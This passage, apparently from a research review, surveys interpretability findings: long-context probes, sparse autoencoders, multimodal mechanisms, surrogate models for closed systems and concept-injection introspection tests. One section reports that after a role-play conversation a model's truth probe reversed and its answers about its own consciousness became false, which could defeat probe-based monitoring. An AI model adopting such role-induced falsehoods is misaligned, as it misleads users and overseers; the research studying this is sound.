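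Some of the test prompts could not have shown a change in representation. The researchers put the request at the start of the prompt, at the end, or just before the last block of code. A token's activations depend only on the tokens before it, so a request at the start has the same activations whether 100 or 900,000 tokens follow. Only the other two positions test whether the representation changes in long prompts. If each position accounted for about a third of the prompts, a 3% miss rate means the windowed probe caught nearly all the requests that came after a large amount of code.

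This is good evidence that a simple probing method can work on a closed MoE model at almost a million tokens. But it covers only one kind of request, and each request makes sense by itself. Other properties, such as whether a statement is true, may depend more on the earlier text.

#### When the conversation changes what a direction means

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested such a property in Gemma 3 27B, an open dense model. They trained a probe to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then measured the gap between its scores for the true and the false answer:

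margin = Σ [score(question, true answer) − score(question, false answer)]

A positive margin means the probe still puts the true answers on the "true" side. The probe's training data included prompts that told the model to answer everything with the opposite of the truth, so that the probe wouldn't just learn which answer the model was about to give.

They then inserted a ready-made conversation in which an assistant gradually claims to be conscious. Afterwards, the margin was still positive for basic science questions but had become negative for questions about the model's own consciousness. The same happened with questions about chakras after a role play on their spiritual power. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to zero, so its answers changed as well as its activations.

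The reversal took only a few exchanges and left the general questions mostly unaffected, so length isn't the cause. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model had apparently played a part. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the activations reflect the role the model is playing. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so experiments on small models could miss it.

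Such a shift has many more chances to occur in a million-token conversation. Better pooling would not help a probe for false statements if the direction it reads had reversed. Researchers would have to check the probe at several points in the conversation, using statements on the topic under discussion as well as general facts.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

Tests of SAEs have used much shorter contexts. *AdaptiveK* (2025) used contexts of 1,024 tokens and reports that its reconstructions point in almost the same direction as the original activations wherever a token appears in the context, with a cosine similarity between 0.954 and 0.957. This rules out a large effect of position within about a thousand tokens, but the longest prompts in the Gemini tests were about a thousand times longer.

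*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varied the length of the training text. Its SAEs learn a number for each feature that describes how strongly it persists over time. When the training text grew from 32 to 512 tokens in Pythia-160M, the median rose from 0.12 to 0.15 and the 95th percentile from 0.39 to 0.50. The paper calls this stable because the values differ far more between features than between text lengths. But both figures rose by about a quarter, and 512 tokens is too short to show whether some features track a topic over a whole book.

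Circuit tracing also gets harder as prompts get longer. If an SAE or transcoder has 20 active features per token in each of 32 layers, a prompt of 100 tokens has 64,000 active features and a prompt of a million has 640 million. Researchers would have to discard almost all of them before tracing how the rest affect one another. The usual method also holds attention patterns fixed, so it can't explain why a head attended to one distant passage over a thousand similar ones. Dilution of attention is most likely to disrupt that step.

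No published experiment seems to have traced the same circuit in one model at both a thousand and a million tokens. Little is known about how prompt length affects the meaning of SAE features beyond a few thousand tokens. These questions are hard to study in open models that accept a million tokens, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi Linear also replace ordinary attention in most or all of their layers. A difference between one of them and a small dense transformer could come from the design or from the prompt length.

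The long-context version of Llama 3 8B avoids that confusion. Researchers could take a prompt that uses a known circuit, such as an induction prompt with "Ada Lovelace" near the start and "Ada" at the end, and insert 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or a million tokens of unrelated text between them. At each length, they would record how much higher the induction head scores "Lovelace" than competing tokens, and what share of the head's attention "Lovelace" receives. A constant score gap with a falling share would indicate dilution, while a shrinking gap would suggest a problem with position or with the earlier head that marks "Lovelace". Repeating the test with similar names in the inserted text would separate the effect of length from that of near matches. The measurement needs only one row of the attention map per head, so most of the compute would go to running the model.

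## Do natively multimodal models handle information differently from text-only models?

In Chameleon and Emu3, two models trained from scratch on text and images, a single token carries much of the image information that reaches the text. Models adapted from text-only ones spread this information over many tokens. Training from scratch may not explain the difference, because the two groups also encode images differently. Training on images can change how a model processes text alone, but the best evidence for this comes from adapted models.

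### What counts as native?

The simplest way to build a multimodal model is to join a trained text model to an image encoder, a network that turns an image into vectors. A small connecting network converts these into vectors the text model can take as input, and developers then train the combined model on images and text. LLaVA is a well-known example of such an adapted model.

*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach late fusion and counts only two other designs as native. In mid-fusion, separate encoders still process each medium, but their outputs feed into a backbone built to combine them. In early fusion, all media enter one shared space from the start, and a single transformer processes them.

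Other researchers define "native" differently. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Apple, counts a model as native only if it was trained from scratch on all media, without a pretrained language model or image encoder. *The Narrow Gate*, discussed below, also requires that the model generate images. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) uses "native" only to describe how images enter and leave the model.

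The same model can count as native in one paper and not in another. An and colleagues count Qwen2.5-VL as native, although its developers built it on an existing text model. How a model fuses images and text is also a separate choice from how it is trained. Shukor and colleagues, for example, trained late-fusion models from scratch. Training history matters most to whether mechanisms carry over from text models, because an adapted model starts with a text model's circuits and a model trained from scratch does not.

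### One token between image and text

*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compares Chameleon and Emu3 with four adapted models (LLaVA, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U). Chameleon and Emu3 replace each small part of an image with a code from a fixed list, so the transformer can predict image tokens the same way it predicts words. In all six models, an end-of-image token marks where the image stops and the text begins.

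#### Image and text vectors

The study first measured how closely the residual stream at image tokens aligned with that at text tokens. In Chameleon, the two were nearly perpendicular, with a median cosine similarity below 0.10 in every layer. In Emu3, the similarity started at about 0.2 and fell to zero. In LLaVA, it also started at about 0.2 but rose to 0.5, and the other adapted models showed a similar rise.

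In Chameleon and Emu3, every cluster of vectors contained only image tokens or only text tokens. In LLaVA's later layers, many clusters contained both.

Perpendicular image and text vectors can still carry related information, so a separation between them doesn't mean that a model keeps two unconnected sets of concepts. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) tested six models that both read and generate images, and found that their image generators could draw pictures of concepts directly from the vectors at text tokens. In five of the models, the pictures showed concepts that the text never named, such as an elephant that a model may have to identify from a question's description before it can answer "Africa".

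#### Where the text looks

Serra and colleagues then gave the models 10,000 pictures of animals, each followed by "This animal is a", and measured which parts of the image the text attended to. In layers 2 to 6 of the smaller Chameleon model, the end-of-image token received 40% to 50% of this attention. In Emu3, it received more than 30% to 40% after layer 10. In LLaVA, it received 10% to 20% in the first half of the network and less than 10% later.

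Attention alone would have been misleading, however, because the last token of the image itself received 66% to 86% of the attention in Chameleon's middle and final layers but held almost no information about the animal. The researchers checked this by finding the 30 images with the most similar vectors at a given token and counting how many showed the same kind of animal. The share was over 40% in Chameleon and over 25% in Emu3 for the end-of-image token, but close to zero for the last image token.

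In LLaVA, the ordinary image tokens held information about image content throughout the network, while the end-of-image token's share fell below 10%. A probe for image content could therefore read just the end-of-image token in Chameleon, but would recover much less from that token in LLaVA.

#### Blocking the token

To test what the models use, the researchers stopped text tokens from attending to the end-of-image token, or to all the other image tokens. The table shows scores for writing captions (on MS-COCO) and answering questions about images (on VQAv2).

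| Model | Captions, normal | End-of-image token blocked | Other image tokens blocked | Questions, normal | End-of-image token blocked | Other image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Emu3 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Pixtral | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
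| Janus | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| VILA-U | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

Chameleon can hardly write captions when the text can't attend to the end-of-image token, but it does fairly well when the text can't attend to the rest of the image. Information from the whole image can then still reach the text through the end-of-image token. In the adapted models, blocking attention to the end-of-image token makes almost no difference.

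The result for Emu3 is weaker. Serra and colleagues report that its performance fell by roughly 50% across tasks, but its score on questions about images fell by only 16%, from 0.57 to 0.48. Blocking the other image tokens lowered that score more. Captions are probably the better test, because a model can guess many answers without seeing the image. Pixtral and VILA-U still scored nearly 0.4 on questions when they could no longer write useful captions.

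#### Swapping the token

The end-of-image token can also change the answer in Chameleon and Emu3. At the best layers, replacing its vector with the one from a picture of a different animal made that animal more likely than the original in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3. The same replacement had no measurable effect in LLaVA.

Adapted models can also have a bottleneck, but at the tokens that receive image information. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, image information went directly only to the final token and the tokens that mark whose turn it is to speak, not to the words of the question. Those few tokens preserved 97.7% of the answer's score.

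### Is training from scratch the cause?

Serra and colleagues suggest that the narrow gate results from a combination of training from scratch, learning to generate images, and using image tokens that describe local detail instead of meaning. They can't separate the effects of these three factors with the models they tested.

| Model | Trained from scratch | Generates images | How it encodes images for reading | Narrow gate |
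|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | yes | yes | discrete codes for local detail | yes |
| Emu3 | yes | yes | discrete codes for local detail | yes, but weaker |
| VILA-U | no | yes | discrete codes from features aligned with text | no |
| Janus | no | yes | encoder aligned with text | no |
| LLaVA | no | no | encoder aligned with text | no |
| Pixtral | no | no | its own image encoder | no |

Janus and VILA-U generate images without a gate, so generating images is not enough to create one. Both models trained from scratch also use codes for local detail, and none of the adapted models do, so the gate could come from the image encoding alone. An encoder aligned with text already supplies vectors that represent "dog" or "beach", whereas a model that receives only local codes must infer what they depict, and it may be useful to collect the result in one place.

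Emu3's developers released separate versions for generating and for understanding images, so Serra and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator to do both. That fine-tuning could have produced some of the image-to-text communication they measured.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less dependent on the gate without changing its architecture. When the researchers fine-tuned the native models on only 15,000 examples with the end-of-image token hidden, the models learned to pass image information through other tokens, and their scores without the gate approached normal. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of data left the gate in place. So two models with the same design and original training can differ in whether they depend on one token.

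Shukor and colleagues at Apple compared a multimodal model trained from scratch with one that started from a text model. Neither had to generate images, and the early-fusion design turns raw image patches into vectors with a single linear layer. Blocking the token after the image in both models would be a cleaner test of whether training history matters when the image encoding stays the same. Shukor and colleagues measured only performance. The model trained from scratch caught up on image captions within 100 billion tokens, but might need up to a trillion to catch up on text and on documents that mix text and images.

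#### Newer open models and Gemini

Many newer models differ from Chameleon in ways that might matter. An and colleagues list Llama 4, Kimi K2.5 and Gemma 4 31B as native, but all three encode images as continuous vectors instead of discrete codes, and they output only text. Serra and colleagues tested no model that combines training from scratch with continuous encoding, so the label "native" is not enough evidence that these newer models have a narrow gate.

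Google describes Gemini as natively multimodal but hasn't fully disclosed how it encodes images, so we can't infer from the Chameleon result whether Gemini has a gate. People with access to its activations could test this with fairly little compute, since the blocking experiment needs no new training.

### Do experts specialise in images or text?

In text-only MoE models, experts can specialise by subject or by text form. In a multimodal model, they can also specialise by modality, a more basic division. Shukor and colleagues studied this in an early-fusion MoE model with 1 billion active parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. Each layer had eight experts, and the router picked one per token.

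If a share p of an expert's tokens come from text, its specialisation score is

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

An expert scores 0 if it receives equal amounts of text and image tokens, 0.53 if 90% of its tokens are of one kind, and 1 if all of them are. Each layer's score is the average of its experts' scores.

Experts specialised by medium most strongly in the early layers, less towards the middle and more again in the last layers. The first layer had the most experts devoted to a single medium. The pattern held for both captioned images and documents that mix images with text. Shukor and colleagues suggest that middle layers represent more abstract content, which text and images can share.

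The comparison between layers is sound because every layer processes the same tokens. But the score, like the selection counts in studies of text models, doesn't measure what the experts contribute. It also comes from a single model with few experts.

The specialisation was useful but incomplete. In a separate comparison, models that learned their own routing predicted both captions and mixed documents better than models forced to send text to one expert and images to another, so sharing some experts between text and images evidently helps. An analysis that used only text would miss the image experts, especially in the early layers.

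### Features that respond to words and pictures

Researchers have also found features in Claude's middle layers that respond to the same concept in very different forms. *Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025), a preliminary report from Anthropic, used SAEs trained on a middle layer of models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. One feature responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages and to the eyes of a face drawn in ASCII art (pictures made from keyboard characters) and in SVG (code that describes shapes such as circles).

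The feature depended on context as well as the symbol. It activated on an "@" below the outline of a head, but not on an "@" alone. When the researchers moved the circles for the eyes above the code that drew the face, the feature stopped responding. The model processes text from top to bottom, so it hadn't yet processed the code that showed the circles were part of a face.

Some features also controlled what the model drew. Tarng and colleagues gave the base model of Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiling face and asked for a similar picture. When they suppressed a feature that normally raises the probability of the word "smile", the model drew a frown. When they suppressed it less strongly, the model drew a straight mouth. The same feature turned an ASCII smile into a frown. Features that raise a word's probability worked better for changing drawings than features that detect a concept.

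This is good evidence that some of Claude's features represent concepts across formats. But SVG and ASCII art are text, so these experiments don't test how Claude processes images. A model trained without images might learn similar features from web pages and code.

SAEs trained only on text can learn features that also respond to images. In Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of these SAEs contained a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that also responded to photographs of the bridge.

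Such shared features don't require native training. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that for most of the object classes it examined, images and text about the same class activated some of the same features in LLaVA 1.5, an adapted model. The result is exploratory, but it means we can't tell from shared features alone whether Claude's developers trained it on images from the start.

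### Does multimodal training change how a model processes text alone?

Most known circuits come from text-only models. They should still be useful for ordinary prompts if learning from images doesn't change how a model processes text. But in the clearest comparison of models before and after image training, text processing changed substantially.

#### From positions to meanings

Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a 12-layer transformer on a text puzzle. A typical prompt lists a red circle and a green triangle, says that the circle is item A and the triangle is item B, and asks which item is red. There are two ways to solve it:

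- Positional binding: "red" is in the first pair and "circle" is in the first pair, so the answer is the item assigned to the shape in that position.
- Symbolic binding: the model copies "red" into the vector for "circle", then uses this content to find the item.

The researchers patched activations between pairs of prompts designed so that the two methods would give different answers. The text-only model relied almost entirely on positions. This worked perfectly for lists of up to eight objects, the longest it had trained on, but its accuracy on longer lists averaged only 37.2%.

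They then continued training the same model with pictures instead of written lists, and finally with both. Afterwards, the model mainly used symbolic binding on text, and its accuracy on longer lists rose to 69.5%, even though the training lists still contained at most eight objects. The researchers suggest that position was useless in pictures because an object such as a red circle could appear anywhere.

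Pictures also take up many tokens, so the model might have improved because it learned to handle longer inputs. To test this, Buzeta and colleagues added meaningless tokens between the words of the text puzzle. This raised the text-only model's accuracy to 57.5%, but the model still relied mainly on positions. Longer inputs therefore explain some of the improvement in accuracy, but not the change of mechanism.

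The same shift appeared in three released pairs of Qwen models. On text-only prompts, the ratio of symbolic to positional binding strength rose from 1.38 in the text model to 1.50 in the vision version for Qwen 2, from 1.22 to 1.28 for Qwen 2.5, and from 1.82 to 2.46 for Qwen 3. The first two increases are small, and the models in a pair can also differ in their other training data, so images may not be the only cause.

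All the Qwen models use both kinds of binding, and training on images seems to change how much a model relies on each. So a researcher who found a positional circuit in a text model might still find it in the vision version, but it could have less influence on the answer.

#### A direction shared by vision and spatial reasoning

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked for traces of vision in text-only reasoning. They subtracted a model's average image vector from its average text vector to get a direction v of length one, then removed that direction while the model processed text:

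h′ = h − (h · v) v

In Chameleon-7B, doing this at one layer cut accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on a task about following written directions, but raised it by 5.6 points on a logic task. So the model needed this direction for some spatial reasoning, even without an image.

The evidence that multimodal training created this dependence is much weaker. Removing Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model, lowered its score on the same task by only 2 points. Zhang and colleagues treat LLaMA-7B as a matching text-only model, but Chameleon's developers trained their model from scratch, so LLaMA-7B isn't an earlier version of it. Since the two models don't share coordinates, Chameleon's direction should have no particular meaning in LLaMA-7B, and removing it had about the same effect as removing a random direction.

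The Qwen comparison avoids this problem because the vision model was developed from the text model. Removing the direction lowered scores on spatial tasks by 30 points more than on control tasks in Qwen3-VL-8B, and by about 34 points more in the text model, Qwen3-8B. The main difference was that the text model also lost about 5 points on every task, while the vision model's control tasks were unaffected. Training on images may have given the direction a more specific role, but the text model already depended on it.

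#### Features and knowledge

Most of a text model's features seem to survive multimodal training. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for three text models with SAEs for their multimodal versions, and classified about 5%, 20% and 13% of the features as changed by the training. To count as changed, a feature had to respond when the model received images, and its direction had to be among the 25% that moved most. The second condition limits how many features can qualify, so the percentages don't measure the total amount of change.

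*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise found that features at text tokens stayed closely aligned with those of the original model. In both studies, the researchers started the new SAE from the old one, which probably makes the two SAEs look more alike. Batra and colleagues also trained theirs on questions about images, so their result doesn't show what happens when the model reads text alone.

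In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven pairs of models, each made up of a text-only model and its vision-trained version. They used text-only questions that require knowing, for example, that a dog is a mammal. The vision-trained version did better in six pairs. But the models' internal arrangement of categories hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.95 between the two versions. In most pairs, both versions also did about equally well when asked directly whether one thing is a kind of another. The vision-trained models seemed to have much the same knowledge but to use it better in context. Qin and colleagues made no causal interventions, so the mechanism behind the improvement is unclear.

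In the earlier work that Qin and colleagues review, multimodal training more often made models worse at text tasks than better. Developers can avoid such changes and preserve the language model's text circuits by freezing its weights while they train the parts that handle images.

A natively multimodal model has no earlier text-only version, so these comparisons can't be repeated on it directly. Researchers would need to train two models from scratch on the same text and add images for only one of them. If they fixed the total training budget instead, images would replace some of the text, and a circuit might be missing from the multimodal model only because it had trained on less text.

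## Can outsiders test whether a finding holds in a closed model?

Outsiders can test whether a closed model relies on the same parts of a prompt as an open one if the developer shares the closed model's output probabilities. They can't test whether the two models share a circuit, because that requires access to the closed model's activations. Google DeepMind had such access when it tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

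Most outside researchers study a surrogate, an open model that stands in for a closed one. The Meta study *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how well surrogates predict the behaviour of other models.

### What log-probabilities reveal

People usually access closed models through an API, an interface that takes a prompt and returns the model's text. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely next tokens.

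The model calculates these from z, its normalised last-layer vector at the final position. Each token t has a learned vector uₜ, and its score is the dot product z · uₜ. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so

log P(t) = z · uₜ − C

C depends on the scores of every token in the vocabulary. Outsiders can't calculate it, because the APIs in this study returned only 19 log-probabilities. But C is the same for every token, so it disappears when they subtract one log-probability from another:

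log P(true) − log P(false) = z · (u_true − u_false)

The left side is the log-odds of "true" over "false". If a model gives "true" a probability of 80% and "false" 4%, the log-odds are log 20, or about 3.0. The right side is, up to a fixed scale, the projection of z onto the direction that separates the two answers, meaning how far z extends along that direction.

An outsider can therefore measure something inside a closed model, but only where z, a vector with thousands of dimensions, falls along one line. If a change to the prompt moves z at right angles to that line, the log-odds stay the same.

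### Comparing two models

Suppose a passage about a bridge has three sentences, and the question is whether cars can use it. Researchers delete each sentence in turn and record how far the log-odds fall. These numbers are invented:

| Deleted sentence | Surrogate's log-odds | Fall | Closed model's log-odds | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | | 4.0 | |
| "The bridge reopened to all traffic in May." | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
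| "Drivers pay a toll to cross it." | 2.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| "It is painted green." | 3.2 | −0.2 | 4.1 | −0.1 |

A sentence's attribution is how far a model's confidence in its answer falls without that sentence. Both models answer "true", but the surrogate relies on the sentence about the reopening and the closed model on the one about the toll. Chlenski and colleagues compare models by r², the share of the variation in one model's attributions that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. For these three pairs of attributions, r² is only 0.07.

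They define four kinds of fidelity:

- Prediction fidelity compares the two models' log-odds across many questions.
- Attribution fidelity compares their attributions.
- Mechanistic fidelity compares internal measurements, such as attention, and requires access to the activations of both models.
- Cross-level fidelity measures how well the surrogate's internal measurements predict the other model's attributions. It requires the surrogate's activations but only log-probabilities from the other model.

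### What the study found

The eleven models were four Llama models, four Qwen 2.5 models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The main benchmark was BoolQ, which has 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. The researchers deleted each sentence of every prompt in turn, including the question and the instructions. They also used ANLI, WinoGrande and RACE, which test inference, filling in blanks and reading comprehension.

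They ran the Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B themselves and treated the other six as closed. Three of those six are larger Llama models, which the researchers used through an API even though the weights are public. So half of the 30 pairs in the last column below don't involve a proprietary model.

| Median r² on BoolQ | Two open models | Open and "closed" model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | 0.65 | 0.67 |
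| Attribution fidelity | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Agreement on average attention | 0.90 | not measurable |
| Surrogate's attention against the other model's attributions | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Measurement noise alone cannot explain why the attribution figure is as low as 0.40, since repeated runs of the same model agreed almost perfectly. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered attribution fidelity between open and closed models further, to 0.13.

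#### Does attention really predict nothing?

The result for attention is near zero partly because attention weights are never negative, while a sentence can push the answer towards either "true" or "false". When Chlenski and colleagues ignored direction, average attention explained about 20% of the variation in the size of the push, and 14% on passage sentences alone.

Another internal measurement, how far a deletion moved the surrogate's z, did better. It explained 43% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions on passage sentences. The abstract that the conference ICML lists for *Surrogate Fidelity* describes both this measurement and attention as only weakly predictive, which understates how well this measurement did on passage sentences.

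The attention scores are also averages over every head and layer, so we can't infer from their high agreement or their poor predictions whether two models share a particular head, such as an induction head.

#### Holding the correct answer fixed

Prediction fidelity is high partly because both models usually know the answer. Suppose two models' log-odds average 3 on true questions and −3 on false ones, and vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 1.5. Even if this variation is completely unrelated in the two models, r² over an equal mix of true and false questions is

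(9 / (9 + 2.25))² = 0.64

This is close to the 0.67 in the study. Attributions are differences between log-odds, so the gap between true and false questions largely cancels.

Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on questions with the same correct answer. The table shows the medians for open and closed pairs.

| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
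| All | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Answer is true | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Answer is false | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Answer is true and both models are right | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Answer is false and both models are right | 0.15 | 0.49 |

The gap nearly disappears when the answer is fixed, and it reverses when both models are right. The last two rows somewhat exaggerate the reversal, because keeping only correct answers narrows the range of log-odds. But the results don't support a general rule that models agree more on answers than on the evidence for them. Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate, since the pairs that scored highest on it also tended to score highest on attribution fidelity.

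#### When a surrogate is most useful

The researchers ranked the BoolQ questions by how strongly Qwen 2.5 14B's answer depended on a single passage sentence. In the top third, the most influential sentence was the same for Qwen and GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the remaining questions. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question matched GPT-4o's most influential sentence 63% of the time in the top third.

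This ranking requires only the surrogate, so researchers can use it to decide which of the surrogate's explanations to trust. It works much less well for the closed model's mistakes. When a closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, their most influential sentences matched only 40% to 49% of the time, even in the top third. This seriously limits its use in safety research, where researchers often need to explain failures that the surrogate may not share.

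### Does the MoE model agree less with dense models?

*The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes Llama 4 Maverick as an early-fusion mixture-of-experts model. If the experts changed which evidence a model uses, Maverick should agree less with the dense surrogates than the dense 70-billion-parameter Llama models do. The table covers the top third of questions for each surrogate and gives r² for attributions of passage sentences.

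| Model compared with the surrogate | Design | r² with Qwen 2.5 14B | r² with Llama 3.1 8B | Same top sentence as Qwen (%) | Same top sentence as Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | dense | 0.61 | 0.57 | 86 | 82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | dense | 0.63 | 0.59 | 86 | 84 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | MoE | 0.59 | 0.58 | 81 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | probably MoE | 0.60 | 0.57 | 83 | 81 |
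| GPT-4o | not disclosed | 0.57 | 0.49 | 82 | 79 |
| GPT-4.1 | not disclosed | 0.45 | 0.40 | 76 | 70 |

Maverick agrees with Qwen slightly less than the dense Llama models do, and with Llama 3.1 8B about as much as they do. The difference is much smaller than that between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. So on this task, at least, there is no sign that a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design makes a model much harder to predict from a dense surrogate. But one confirmed MoE model isn't enough to measure the effect of the design, particularly because Maverick's training also differed.

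Similar attributions wouldn't show that the models use similar circuits either. Deleting the dictionary entry "mango=wood" from a prompt would stop both a dense transformer and a hybrid from finding mango's value. Their attributions would agree even though the hybrid uses recurrent layers to work out which entry to look up.

The study covers only classification, where researchers know in advance which few tokens can be answers. It also leaves out Claude and GPT-5, because their APIs don't return log-probabilities. Surrogates for these models could be better or worse than the ones in the tables, and researchers can't use this method to find out which.

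### When a finding from Claude fails in an open model

Researchers can also start from a result on a closed model and look for it in an open one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models notice changes to their own activations. Lindsey added a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to the residual stream and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. At the best strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time.

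*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a post by an independent researcher on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to replicate emergent introspection in the largest dense Llama model. The researcher injected two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at layer 84 of 126. A trial counted as a success only if Llama immediately reported the injection, named the concept and stayed coherent. None of the 400 trials succeeded. Weak injections had no visible effect, while strong ones made the model repeat words such as "caps". Tests at layers 70, 90 and 100 also failed.

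The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training of its largest models. The difference could also come from the architecture, since Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether Claude is dense. Or the experiment could be at fault, because the researcher rounded Llama's weights to 8 bits, used different injection software from Anthropic's and tried only two concepts. We can't tell which explanation is right from a failure in one model.

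#### The same model, with a different result

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the same Llama model with 821 concepts and a wider range of layers, and got a positive result. Llama reported an injection in 31.7% of coherent responses when they injected a concept at layer 30, but in only 4.3% at layer 70. It never reported one in 50 control trials without an injection.

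The failed replication injected late in the network, as the Claude experiment had, but Llama performs badly there. At layer 80, Llama named the right concept in 0.7% of coherent responses. At that rate, 400 coherent responses would contain about three successes, and many responses to strong injections weren't coherent. The choice of layer could therefore explain most of the failure, even if the two models have the same abilities.

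The choice of concepts may have mattered too. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 258 of 500 concepts had detection rates below 32% in the dense model Gemma 3 27B. If concepts vary as much in Llama, two chosen at random would both come from the hard-to-detect half about a quarter of the time.

In other replications, both MoE and dense models detected injections, which makes a simple architectural explanation unlikely. Lederman and Mahowald got detection rates of up to 53.9% in the MoE model Qwen3-235B. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) reproduced Anthropic's result in the dense Llama 3.1 8B.

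#### Training changes the result within one architecture

Macar and colleagues provide better evidence about training because they compared versions of the same model. OLMo-3.1-32B couldn't distinguish injections from controls after pre-training or after fine-tuning on example answers. After preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, its false positives fell to almost zero while it still detected some injections.

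Removing a direction associated with refusals from Gemma 3 27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from zero to 7.3%. The post was therefore right to suspect post-training, but the ability isn't specific to Anthropic's post-training.

#### What did the models detect?

It is less clear that the open models are introspecting. Lederman and Mahowald found that when Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. When concepts were injected at many of the layers, Qwen was about as likely to claim that another model had received an injection as to claim that it had received one itself. At some layers, it reported injections in itself more often, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain its reports.

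*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often mistook these trials for injections, which suggests that they detect something unusual rather than a change to their activations.

*Introspection or entropy?*, another LessWrong post, reports tests on 14 open models. Injections tended to make the models less certain of any yes-or-no answer, including answers to factual questions such as whether the Earth is flat. On average, injections shifted answers about injected thoughts no more than they shifted answers to the factual questions.

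That experiment left the injection on while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts only while Qwen-32B processed the first turn of the conversation, and still found signs in its output probabilities that it had detected the injection. The vector couldn't have directly pushed the model towards a word in its answer, because the injection had stopped by then. So two teams can disagree about whether a finding transfers because one stopped the injection sooner than the other.

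### What access would allow a direct test?

The access researchers need depends on the claim:

| Access to the closed model | What outsiders could test |
|---|---|
| Text only | Whether deleting a sentence changes the answer |
| Log-probabilities | How much each deletion changes the odds of an answer |
| Permission to read activations | Whether probes and SAEs work, where heads attend and which experts run |
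| Permission to change activations | Which components a behaviour depends on, and whether the model detects injections |
| Training checkpoints and matched models | Whether architecture or training causes a difference |

Outsiders who can see only a model's text output can estimate its log-odds by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, if the API lets them sample from the model's actual probabilities. This works only when the model is fairly unsure. At log-odds of 4, the less likely answer appears about once in 56 samples. At log-odds of 10, it appears about once in 22,000. GPT-4.1's log-odds on BoolQ sometimes exceeded 30, where observing the less likely answer would require trillions of samples.

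Log-probabilities avoid this problem, but researchers also need a fixed version of the model. Chlenski and colleagues got identical results from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in five repeated runs, but these differed from results they had collected about two months earlier. Without a fixed version, a replication may fail only because the company has updated its model.

Researchers have to read and change activations to test a circuit. They don't necessarily need a copy of the weights, because a company could run the researchers' code on its own servers and return only the results. In models that use expert routing or token selection, the code would also need to be able to hold these fixed.

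To address the dispute over Claude directly, a test would inject one concept and ask about another, to see whether Claude can tell that they don't match, which the open models in *Introspection or entropy?* couldn't do. In the comments on the failed Llama replication, the researcher points out that only someone at Anthropic could run this test on Claude. Outsiders would need permission to choose the concept, layer and strength, because testing only the settings that worked in an open model could repeat the mistake made with Llama.

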